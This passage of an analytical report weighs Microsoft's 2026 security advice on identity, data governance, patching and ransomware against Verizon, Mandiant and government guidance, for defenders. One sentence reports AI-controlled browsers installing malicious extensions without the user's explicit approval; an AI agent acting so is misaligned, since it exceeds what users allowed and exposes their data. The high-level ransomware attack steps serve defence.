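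Microsoft's survey found that 58% of employees use personal credentials to reach AI tools for work, up from 53% a year earlier. A company generally can't set retention periods or search logs for those accounts. Blocking unapproved tools on company laptops helps, but many employees will use their phones instead unless they have an approved tool that meets their needs.

### Chat histories

When an employee pastes part of a salary spreadsheet into a chatbot, the copy is no longer covered by the original folder's access list and often loses the file's sensitivity label.

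The malicious browser extensions described in the 2026 edition, which had nearly 900,000 installs, collected such copies. Microsoft's investigation found that they recorded excerpts of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with almost every web address the user visited, including internal sites. They sent the data out at regular intervals over ordinary encrypted web connections, then cleared the local copy. Users could decline the collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. In some cases, AI-controlled browsers downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

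Users got little protection from the official store. One of the two main extensions had 600,000 users and Google's "Featured" badge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). The extensions have been removed from the store, but that doesn't recover the conversations they took.

These extensions could read a conversation as the browser displayed it, after the user had signed in and the browser had decrypted the page, so neither a passkey nor encrypted storage would have stopped them. The most direct control is to allow only approved extensions on company computers. If staff find a malicious one, they should also replace any password or key that the user pasted into a chat while it was installed.

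Deleting old chats limits what an intruder finds after taking over someone's chatbot account, but it doesn't help against an extension that copies chats immediately. Investigators may also need those chats to work out what an intruder asked. A company therefore has to choose a retention period that serves both purposes and restrict who can read the logs.

### Deleting what no one needs

Deleting a file protects it even from someone who takes over an administrator's account, provided no copies remain. Deletion also removes outdated material that could lead an AI assistant to give wrong answers. The owner has to check legal requirements first, since payroll records often have to be kept for a minimum period.

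Microsoft's guide recommends setting rules to delete obsolete files automatically and archiving inactive material that still has value. Copilot doesn't process archived files, so archiving makes sense for salary records that the company must keep but rarely consults, as long as few accounts can restore them. Staff should also look for copies in exports and email attachments, because deleting the original spreadsheet doesn't remove them.

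### When the attacker has an authorized account

Many of these controls are weaker if the attacker takes over Dana's account instead of Omar's, because Dana needs the salary file for her work.

| Control | What it can stop | What an attacker can still do as Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | Nothing directly | Open the file, and perhaps search for the label to find other valuable files |
| Encrypted storage | Reading a stolen disk | Open the file, because the service decrypts it for Dana |
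| Encryption attached to the file | Opening a copy without an authorized account | Read the file and photograph the screen |
| DLP rule | Sending recognized data through a monitored channel | Disguise the data or use another channel |
| Narrow permissions | Opening files that Dana doesn't need | Open the salary file |

Encryption attached to the file can also make stolen copies unreadable once the company disables Dana's account, if each copy has to check with the company before it opens. This fails if the attacker has already saved the contents in another form, or if the software lets people open the file offline for several weeks. The Thales survey found that 47% of sensitive cloud data was unencrypted. Encrypting that data is worthwhile, but encrypting the storage alone would not keep out someone who signs in as Dana.

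DLP rules are most useful here for slowing the attacker and raising an alarm. An attacker who tries to email the labeled spreadsheet to an outside address may trigger a block and an alert within seconds. Downloading it to an unmanaged computer may trigger neither, so companies should restrict downloads of sensitive files to devices they manage.

### Evidence that data controls work

There is much less evidence on whether data controls reduce harm than on how common oversharing is. Netwrix, a security vendor, reported that 43% of organizations where AI had greatly increased the number of identities needing access had suffered a breach in the past year, compared with 11% of those where AI had not materially changed access (Digital IT News, *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness*, 2026).

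The gap persisted even among organizations that were ahead on core practices, including data visibility. This may mean that knowing where data is doesn't help much until someone also restricts access to it. But the comparison doesn't establish that wider access caused the breaches. Organizations that adopt AI heavily may be larger and more attractive to attackers, and those with better monitoring may notice more breaches.

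A company could test data controls directly, at fairly low cost, by correcting permissions in a randomly chosen half of its departments. A red team would then get one ordinary account in each department, with the AI assistant and a fixed amount of time. The difference in how many sensitive files the testers reached in the two groups would measure the effect on exposure, though not on the number of attacks. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for data controls rests mainly on the fact that an account can't retrieve a file that it has no permission to open and no copy of.

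### Measures of completion

In its takeaway on finding weaknesses, Microsoft advises security teams to report how much exposure they have removed instead of how many patches they have installed. The same principle applies to data, because a team can label thousands of files overnight without restricting access to any of them. The main measure should therefore be the number of sensitive files accessible to people the owner has not approved.

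That number can also fall without the data becoming any safer. Purview lets reviewers mark flagged items as resolved if they judge them not to be at risk, so someone independent should recheck a sample of those decisions. The company should separately count the sites it has only hidden from the assistant and set a date for staff to fix each one.

For ownership, the company should measure the share of sensitive sites whose owner has confirmed the access list in, say, the past six months. For labeling, it should measure both the share of marked files that are sensitive and the share of sensitive files that the classifier missed. The second is hard to estimate because, in the million-file example, a random sample of 1,000 unmarked files would contain only one or two sensitive ones on average. Checking folders where sensitive files are likely, such as payroll and legal, will reveal more of the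 misses but won't give an error rate for the whole company.

Staff can test the result by planting a fake salary file with a unique phrase in a restricted folder and asking the assistant about it from an account like Omar's. They should also search for the phrase and try a direct link to the file, since the link may work even if the assistant and search don't show the file. From an account like Dana's, they can try to email the file outside the company and upload it to an unapproved chatbot. Repeating these tests every quarter and recording how long staff take to close each gap will show whether the company is correcting oversharing faster than employees create it.

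## Attacks that identity and data controls do not stop

Some intrusions begin without a stolen sign-in or an overshared file. An attacker can exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server, plant malicious code in software that a company's programmers download, or break into a router or firewall at the edge of the company's network. Identity and data controls start to matter when the attacker next looks for accounts and files to use.

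### Flaws in internet-facing software

A web server has to answer requests from strangers. It normally requires them to sign in before it does anything important, but a flaw in the code that reads requests can let an attacker run commands without signing in. Those commands run with the server program's permissions, so switching employees from passwords to passkeys does not prevent this attack.

The ransomware group Storm-1175 specializes in such flaws. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) counts more than 16 that the group has exploited since 2023, mostly after their disclosure but before many customers had installed the fix. A typical attack then runs roughly as follows:

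1. The attackers leave a program on the server that lets them return, and often create a new administrator account there.
2. They copy credentials from the computer's memory.
3. They use those credentials and remote management tools to reach other machines, sometimes including the server that holds the company's directory of accounts.
4. They change the antivirus settings so that it won't block the ransomware.
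5. They copy files to their own cloud storage and deploy Medusa across the network.

Identity controls can interrupt the second and third steps. Tiered administration keeps top-level administrators' credentials out of the web server's memory. Giving each machine a different local administrator password prevents attackers from using one stolen password on the others. Data controls limit what the attackers find on the first server. If a file-transfer server deletes files after delivery, a breach may expose only a few days' worth instead of everything customers have ever sent.

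AI systems can also be the exposed software. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks on LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests from a company's applications to AI models. The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Narrow permissions limit what attackers can do with the stolen credentials, but do little to stop the mining, which uses the compromised machine's own computing power.

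### Compromised open-source components

Most modern software includes packages that outside volunteers or companies publish for free. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and releases a malicious version of a package, a customer's build system may download it automatically and run it with the build system's permissions. A passkey on the publisher's account might prevent this, but the customer doesn't control that account.

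According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, attacks hit major open-source ecosystems roughly every ten days, and more often during the second quarter of 2026. One campaign, Megalodon, planted backdoors in 5,561 GitHub repositories in under six hours. Many repositories have few or no users, so the count doesn't show how many companies ran the code.

Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory of software, checking where packages come from, and preparing to contain a bad package quickly. A valid signature is evidence of a program's origin but doesn't prove that the program is safe. In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted Fox Tempest, a service that obtained genuine signing certificates for malware, and revoked more than a thousand of the certificates.

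A company can still limit what a malicious package reaches. The build system's account should not be able to open customer records, and its credentials should expire within minutes or hours. Programmers should test with invented data. But once the company ships the malicious code to its live servers, the code can read whatever those servers can read.

### Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways

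Edge devices connect a company's network to the internet. They are attractive targets because they must accept outside traffic, and many can't run the security software that would detect an attack on a laptop. A compromised remote-access gateway may also let an attacker capture passwords or tokens as employees connect.

Passkeys help here because a captured signature works only once, though a captured token may still work. Companies can also make every internal application check the user's account and device, so a connection isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network. If the gateway looks up employees in the company directory, its account should be able to read only the entries it needs.

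Microsoft suggests protecting web servers by moving them off the public internet and having employees reach them through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that usually ends at an edge device. This exposes fewer systems but makes the VPN gateway more important. Storm-1175 has exploited flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product, so a company that follows this advice has to patch its gateway especially quickly.

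### What the numbers measure

Nearly 40,000 CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entries, which are numbered public records of software flaws, appeared in the first half of 2026. Microsoft says the annual total is "on track to roughly double", which looks too high. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) gives a total of 48,000 for 2025, so doubling would require 96,000. The cheat sheet estimates 72,000 for 2026, an increase of 50%.

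Either total would be a record, but neither measures danger directly. Better tools for finding flaws raise the count even when attackers do nothing new, and no company runs more than a small part of the affected software. Hackread, citing the research firm VulnCheck, reports that attackers used only about 1% of 2025's flaws, or roughly 480.

The speed figures measure different intervals:

| Figure | Start | End |
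|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours, median | Discovery of a flaw "in the wild" | Weaponization, when a working attack exists |
| 5.3 hours, median | A cloud container starts | The first attempt to exploit it |
| 24 hours, fastest case | Storm-1175 breaks in | The group deploys ransomware |

The first median almost certainly covers only flaws for which someone built a working attack. If it covered all 40,000, more than half would have had a working attack within a day, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% exploitation rate. The median also measures the time until an attack exists, not until someone uses it against a particular company.

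DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft compared the time AI takes to weaponize a flaw with the 30 to 60 days that organizations can take to fix critical flaws in externally facing systems. Subtracting one interval from the other would be a mistake because the first begins when a flaw is discovered, and a company can't start installing a fix until one exists.

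The container figure is a good reason to fix a container's software before starting it, since a weekly scan could come days after the first attack.

Many of Storm-1175's attacks took five to six days after the break-in, though the fastest took 24 hours. The group also exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business applications, on 25 April 2025, one day after the flaw was disclosed. An attack that matched both speeds would leave a company about two days between learning of a flaw and losing its files.

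Exploitation looks slower by other measures. Rapid7's *The Attack Cycle is Accelerating* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean was 28.5. A flaw may be listed after the first attack, so these figures may overstate the time defenders have.

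### Patching faster

Microsoft's red team warns that "a patch is also a disclosure". An attacker can compare a program before and after an update and work out from the changed code what was wrong with the old version. AI makes this faster and more reliable. According to Microsoft, the control that matters is therefore how quickly customers install a patch, because machines without it still have the flaw.

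Many organizations are slow to install updates. Fewer than half of the enterprise devices in a sample had installed a Windows update two weeks after its release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026). The delay is more serious on a public server than on a laptop that accepts no outside connections.

Installing updates quickly also carries risks. A faulty patch can take down a working system, and The Stack's *Defender under attack, HTTP/2 bomb and other record Patch Tuesday notes* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-reporting program, about possible quality problems in Microsoft's growing volume of fixes. A company that installs every new version of an open-source package immediately may be among the first to install a malicious one. A sensible compromise is to hold routine package updates for several days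 but let urgent security fixes through after a quick check. For servers, staff can patch one machine, watch it for an hour or two, and then patch the rest.

If a fix isn't ready or needs longer testing, defenders can use a virtual patch in the meantime, which is a filter in front of the server that blocks requests resembling a known attack. Microsoft launched such a product in November 2026 with a post titled *The patch window is closing. Put time back on the defender’s side* (2026). The filter doesn't remove the flaw, so an attacker who phrases the request differently may still reach it.

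Immediate patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch is released. Storm-1175 exploited two flaws a week before their public disclosure. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports that the security company Mandiant puts the mean time to exploitation at seven days before a patch. That average doesn't show that most patches arrive too late, because a few flaws exploited months early could produce it.

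Much of the danger also comes from old flaws. According to DIGIT, 58% of the detections linked to the five leading CVEs Microsoft examined involved one flaw first disclosed in 2020. Detections can include failed attempts, but attackers would have little reason to keep trying if no systems still had the flaw. A company that missed that patch needs a better inventory of its systems more than a faster update process.

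### Exposure instead of patch counts

Exposure management means continuously finding the systems an attacker could reach, judging what a break-in would lead to, and fixing the most dangerous paths first. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, recommend ranking flaws by likelihood of exploitation, exposure and "blast radius", the damage that could follow. Blast radius depends heavily on permissions, so a flaw on a server whose account can open every customer record should be fixed before the same flaw on an isolated test machine.

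Suppose 20 public servers share a flaw that attackers are using. If staff patch all 20 on day 30, the company accumulates 20 × 30 = 600 server-days of exposure. If they find that 15 serve only employees, take those off the public internet after one day, and patch the other five after three days, the total is 15 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 30 server-days. The second approach cuts exposure from the internet by 95% with five patches instead of 20. The other 15 servers still need the fix, because an intruder already inside the network could reach them.

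Microsoft wants teams to report reduced exposure, detection coverage, and time to mitigate. These numbers depend on a complete inventory. If nobody knows about an old server, its exposure isn't counted.

### Connecting signals and responding sooner

An attack like Storm-1175's leaves traces in several systems. A web server logs a strange request, a new administrator account appears, someone installs a remote management tool, and the firewall records a large upload. Each event could be ordinary work, but all four on the same machine within three hours should prompt an immediate response, even at night.

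Microsoft calls this signal correlation. It requires logs in one place, with accurate clocks and consistent names so that software can match accounts and devices across them. Logs from edge devices are often missing, so they should be among the first to add. The cheat sheet describes an unapproved remote management tool as one of the most reliable signs of an intrusion in progress, so listing the approved tools is a useful early step that takes little work.

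Software can isolate a machine, disable an account or revoke its sessions without waiting for staff when a detection exceeds a chosen confidence level. AI can also summarize incidents and write searches for related activity, which especially helps small teams. The cheat sheet describes these functions but does not measure how many attacks they stop. Automatic action suits a single laptop better than a payment server, where a false alarm could halt sales, so Microsoft advises human oversight of high-risk actions.

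In a case Microsoft calls Storm-2885, an attacker used a privileged cloud account to close some security alerts and downgrade others. Any account that can do this needs the same protection as the account of a sign-in system administrator.

### Planning for recovery

Attackers target backups because they are the obvious defense against ransomware. Storm-1175 has recovered passwords from Veeam backup software and used them to reach more machines. Mandiant also found attackers targeting backup systems more precisely in its investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

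At least one backup should therefore be out of reach of the company's ordinary administrator accounts. Staff should practice restoring whole services, because a payroll database is of little use if the sign-in system it relies on is still down. They should also restore onto patched machines, or the attackers can return through the same flaw.

### Dividing a small team's time

Two hypothetical companies have 150 employees each. One is a law firm that keeps its mail and files in cloud services and owns little besides laptops and a firewall. The other sells event tickets through 60 internet-facing servers and builds its own software from open-source packages. Each has two technicians who together can spare 400 hours over three months. The split of hours below is a judgment and would vary with the state of each company's systems.

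| Work | Law firm | Ticket seller |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 180 hours | 120 hours |
| Data | 120 hours | 60 hours |
| Patching and exposure | 60 hours | 180 hours |
| Alerts and recovery | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The law firm's cloud providers patch the servers that hold its files. The firm's technicians should spend the first day or two turning on automatic updates for laptops and checking that the firewall still receives fixes. They can then move administrators and staff to passkeys, close old accounts, and correct who has access to client files, starting with the most sensitive cases.

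The ticket seller should also protect its administrators' accounts in the first week, since that takes only a few hours. It should then list everything reachable from the internet, remove what doesn't need to be there, and fix any flaw listed in CISA's catalogue. Most of its remaining account work is on the servers and the build system, including giving the people who run them elevated access only temporarily. The quickest data work is deleting customer records it no longer needs. Spending all 400 hours on patching would leave it with little protection against a flaw that has no patch yet.

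Several circumstances would change these plans. If attackers begin exploiting a flaw in the law firm's firewall, the technicians should stop enrolling passkeys and fix or disconnect the firewall that day. If the firm is about to introduce an AI assistant, it should secure its most sensitive folders before the wider passkey rollout. If a hosting company took over the ticket seller's server maintenance, the seller could shift perhaps 100 hours from patching to account security, but it should check the contract first, because many hosts update the operating system but not the customer's own application. If either company has never restored a backup, it should try restoring one before starting any work that will take a month.

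## How commentators received the advice and how it compares with other evidence

Most of the public response to the 2026 edition came from journalists who reported its findings and Microsoft employees who promoted it. Independent assessment was scarce through early December 2026, so government guidance and other organizations' breach data are a better check on Microsoft's priorities than the reception.

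### What journalists and Microsoft stressed

Geller's headline on identity and data governance has a subheading about automated ransomware. The article opens with faster attacks and the strain AI puts on systems that organizations have long overlooked.

Coker's article covers Microsoft's call for AI-based defenses before the company's identity advice. It doesn't mention the advice on oversharing, and it quotes only Microsoft. WinFuture led with attackers' head start in using AI.

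Graham Turner of DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, emphasized how slowly organizations patch. Turner also reported that Microsoft detected ClickFix commands running on more than 1.1 million devices between February and early May 2026, about an eightfold increase. Someone who read only one of these articles might conclude that Microsoft's main advice was to buy AI defenses, patch faster or clean up accounts, depending on the article.

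Microsoft's own promotion also varied. Its cheat sheet starts with speed and then turns to autonomous attacks, whereas the podcast episode that N2K CyberWire distributed gives identity more prominence. The episode's host, Elliot Volkman, is a director at Microsoft Threat Intelligence, although the episode could pass for outside coverage.

On 24 November, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the United Nations Security Council that the median time to weaponize a flaw was under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks*. That figure is a more direct argument for faster patching than for identity or data controls.

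The clearest independent discussion is the 21 October episode of Ctrl+Alt+Azure. Its hosts are Jussi Roine, who runs the company Not Bad Security, and Tobias Zimmergren, a technology executive who used to work at Microsoft. The show notes link to instructions for blocking device code sign-in, one way around a passkey, but contain no endorsement or criticism of Microsoft's priorities.

The lack of published criticism is weak evidence of agreement. Specialists may have had little to add because the measures are familiar, or they may not have read the full 103-page report. Reactions to the 2025 edition can't show whether specialists agree with the current advice, because they concern different figures and an earlier stage of AI-assisted attacks.

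### The objection that Microsoft sells the remedies

Microsoft sells Entra for managing identities and Purview for governing data, so it has a financial incentive to tell customers to worry about identity and data. The web page that carries Cox's launch post links to both products, to pricing and to free trials.

This conflict of interest doesn't explain why Microsoft would favor identity over other defenses, because Microsoft also sells Defender for detecting attacks and Sentinel for analyzing security logs. It could have put almost any kind of defense first and still had a product to sell.

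The conflict of interest matters more for Microsoft's advice on connecting signals, because products are usually easier to connect when they all come from one supplier, and Microsoft is one of the few companies that sell nearly the whole set. A customer should ask for evidence that a single-supplier system detects more attacks than a well-connected mix of products from several suppliers.

The main reply to the objection is that the core measures are much older than Microsoft's current products. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Passkeys use open standards, and many companies make compatible hardware keys. Okta and others sell sign-in systems, Varonis sells tools for finding overshared files, and closing a departed contractor's account requires no new product.

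Support also comes from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that doesn't sell Entra or Purview. Its vendor-neutral list of security controls includes managing accounts and limiting access. The center's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* connects those controls to a finding that credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39% of breaches.

This reply is a stronger defense of the measures than of Microsoft's data, which still reflect its own customers and tools. Cost is also a fair concern, because Microsoft has reserved some of the relevant features, such as temporary administrator roles, for more expensive licenses. Before buying an upgrade, a company can remove unused accounts, cancel company-wide links and require stronger sign-in with the tools it already has.

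### Verizon's breach data

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). According to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the latest edition covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors supplied data, including police forces, insurers and incident response firms.

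Verizon found that attackers most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches. Phishing followed at 16%, credential abuse at 13% and pretexting at 6%. Pretexting means using an invented story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. These shares leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

Credential abuse fell to 13% from 22% in the previous edition, when it was the leading cause. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that Verizon now reports pretexting separately from credential abuse, and Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon attributes some of the decline to this change. If every pretexting case would previously have counted as credential abuse, adding the 6% for pretexting would give a comparable 2026 figure of 19%. The new method could therefore account for up to six points of the nine-point drop, but software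 flaws would still lead by a wide margin.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* reports that some experts warned against treating credential abuse as a secondary concern. They were responding to Verizon rather than to Microsoft, but the 39% figure supports their warning, since credential abuse occurs somewhere in an attack three times as often as it begins one. That is the best available evidence for Microsoft's argument that accounts matter after the break-in, though it doesn't show how many of the abused accounts had more access than they needed.

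The way Verizon groups its categories also affects the ranking. Software flaws are the largest single cause of breaches, so an organization that looked only at the top cause would start with patching. But phishing, credential abuse and pretexting together make up 35% of breaches, slightly more than software flaws, so an organization that grouped them as "people and accounts" would find the two priorities close.

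Verizon's data also fits Microsoft's claim that AI mostly amplifies existing methods. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques, defined as those with one or no known earlier examples. Verizon calls for "Refinement, not revolution", but most of its data predates the laboratory attacks of spring 2026.

The same timing complicates the explanation for the rise in exploited flaws from 20% to 31% in a year. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the data came before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and attributes the rise to slow patching. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%, and the median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Microsoft's smaller increase, which Coker links to AI, may have some of the same causes.

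Verizon's findings on data governance are less direct. Verizon reports that 67% of people who use AI services on company devices do so through accounts the company doesn't control. Source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI models in violation of company rules. These findings support the advice to govern what employees share with AI tools, but they measure risky behavior, not any harm it caused.

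A company can follow Microsoft's advice carefully on its own systems and still be exposed through a supplier that doesn't. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches. Among outside suppliers, only 23% had completely fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and misconfigured permissions, resolving half of the problems found took almost eight months.

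### Mandiant's investigations and the limits of comparison

Mandiant, which Google owns, bases its annual M-Trends report on breaches that its own staff investigate. M-Trends 2026 draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Attackers most often got in through software flaws (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%), while email phishing accounted for only 6%.

| | Microsoft | Verizon | Mandiant |
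|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2025 to June 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Main source of cases | Its own services and customers | Almost a hundred contributors | Its own investigations |
| Software flaws | 24% | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 23% | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |

The Verizon dates used here come from Help Net Security and cover a full year. Verizon's summary gives a longer period, October 2024 through November 2025. By Help Net Security's dates, Verizon's and Microsoft's data overlap for only four months.

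The organizations in the table count different things, so their figures don't show that Microsoft's customers face more phishing or are better at patching. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorized. It would probably count the Storm-3168 attack, which involved deletions but no confirmed theft, as an incident and not as a breach.

The mix of victims matters as well. Verizon's figures for four industries, all produced with the same method, differ considerably:

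| Industry | Software flaws | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Suppose one investigator's cases are split equally between manufacturing and finance, and another's are 10% manufacturing and 90% finance. At Verizon's rates of 38% for manufacturing and 22% for finance, the first would find that software flaws caused 30% of breaches (0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 22) and the second about 24% (0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 22). The difference in clients alone would produce a gap nearly as large as the one between Verizon's and Microsoft's figures.

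The industry figures are also more useful for planning than the overall ones. In finance, phishing and credential abuse together account for 35% of breaches, well above the share for software flaws, so a bank has good reason to start by securing sign-in. In manufacturing, they account for 24%, while software flaws account for 38%.

Even Microsoft's own figures are hard to reconcile. DIGIT cites data from Microsoft Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts watch for attacks on customers' systems. In those data, 30% of initial access came from users running something malicious and 20% from valid accounts. Added to the 54% in Coker's three categories, this makes 104%, so the figures must come from different sets of cases or overlapping categories.

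All three sources still rank software flaws first or nearly first, despite their different samples and methods. That agreement is more reliable than any one percentage, and it weakens the case for putting off patching until the identity work is finished.

### What government agencies recommend

Guidance from the US and UK cybersecurity agencies supports most of Microsoft's identity advice. CISA, the US agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a voluntary set of basic protections. The goals include phishing-resistant sign-in, separate accounts for administrative work, and prompt removal of access when employees leave. They also include fixing known exploited flaws in internet-facing systems.

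The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme aimed at common attacks. It has five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. To be certified, organizations must use multifactor authentication for cloud services and install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. The 14-day limit is about a third of the 43-day median that Verizon reports, although the two figures cover different sets of flaws.

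Data governance is less prominent in this guidance. It isn't one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, although limiting user access covers part of it. The NCSC's broader *10 Steps to Cyber Security* lists data security, alongside identity and access management and vulnerability management.

The agencies have no products to sell, which makes their support for the identity measures valuable. But they don't base their guidance on a single set of breach figures or rank identity above patching. Their advice is closer to a minimum for every organization, so it offers little help to a company that has already met it and has to decide what to do next.

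### Microsoft's own security record

Microsoft has had serious failures of identity security. In 2023 a Chinese state-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Services trust access tokens signed with such a key, so the attackers forged tokens and used them to read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the attackers use it for business and government accounts too. Passkeys would not have protected customers, because the attackers never had to sign in.

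The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage. The company could not determine how the attackers had obtained the key. The US State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft then provided only with a more expensive license. Microsoft later made more logs available to other customers.

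Another intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, began with the kind of neglected account that Microsoft now tells customers to remove. A Russian state group, Midnight Blizzard, guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. The group then used an old test application with excessive permissions to access the email of Microsoft's senior leaders.

Microsoft has since reported progress through its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. In September 2024 it said its sign-in systems now created, stored and automatically replaced signing keys in dedicated security hardware, and that it had removed 730,000 unused applications. By November 2025, phishing-resistant sign-in covered nearly all its employees' accounts. The US government dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, which removed the most obvious outside body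 to check these claims.

The Midnight Blizzard intrusion shows why the advice still makes sense, but Storm-0558 exposed a risk that the advice can increase. When a company uses one sign-in system for every application, a failure at the supplier can expose them all at once. Changing suppliers doesn't remove the risk, since attackers also broke into Okta's customer support system in 2023. A customer can ask any supplier how often it replaces its signing keys, whether a key for one service could work on another, and which logs come with the basic license. The customer can also protect its most important backups with credentials that don't depend on that supplier.
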